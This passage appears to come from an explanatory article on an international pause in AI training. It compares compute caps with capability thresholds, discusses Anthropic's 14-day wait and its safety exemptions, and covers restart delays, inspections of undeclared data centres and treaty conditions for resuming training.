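**What to limit.** A limit on the size of each training run leaves researchers free to improve their methods with any number of smaller runs. Lifland prefers a limit on all the computing power used for research because it would slow that improvement. This limit would still need to fall over time as methods improved. The AI Futures Project's plan would let companies use up to 5 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable. If methods became nine times more efficient, that share would be equivalent to 45 per cent of the total with the original methods, and at 36 times it would be equivalent to 180 per cent. But researchers with so little computing power would probably improve their methods more slowly.

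Amodei would rather restrict models that reach certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. This targets the danger more directly, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure capability, preferably before training finished. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

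Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on safety and security, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which projects qualify. An outside reviewer could approve projects in advance and refuse those likely to make training more efficient, but this would exclude some useful safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests publishing the results of permitted research, which might spread more efficient methods to everyone.

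**How long a restart should take.** Governments could slow restarts by requiring visible steps first, such as reconnecting chips they had separated or replacing chips that can run models but not train them. Both sides would have to accept similar delays, because a country that slowed only its own restart could need 90 days while its rival needed 5. Checking those delays would also be sensitive. Daley notes that data-centre inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which the other side would want to know if it planned to break the agreement.

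Slow restarts at declared data centres would offer little protection against a secret one. Baker found that international nuclear inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities when their system concentrated on declared ones, and that stronger inspections came later. For AI, he recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments have the legal authority to expand quickly.

**Who may end the pause.** Anthropic set conditions for its teams to return to their old work, and a treaty could likewise set conditions for resuming training. Outside evaluators could check that these were met before training restarted. The treaty could also require advance notice, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty required 90 days before withdrawal. If both sides could restart within days, the notice requirement would protect them only as long as monitors could quickly detect a training run started without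 notice.
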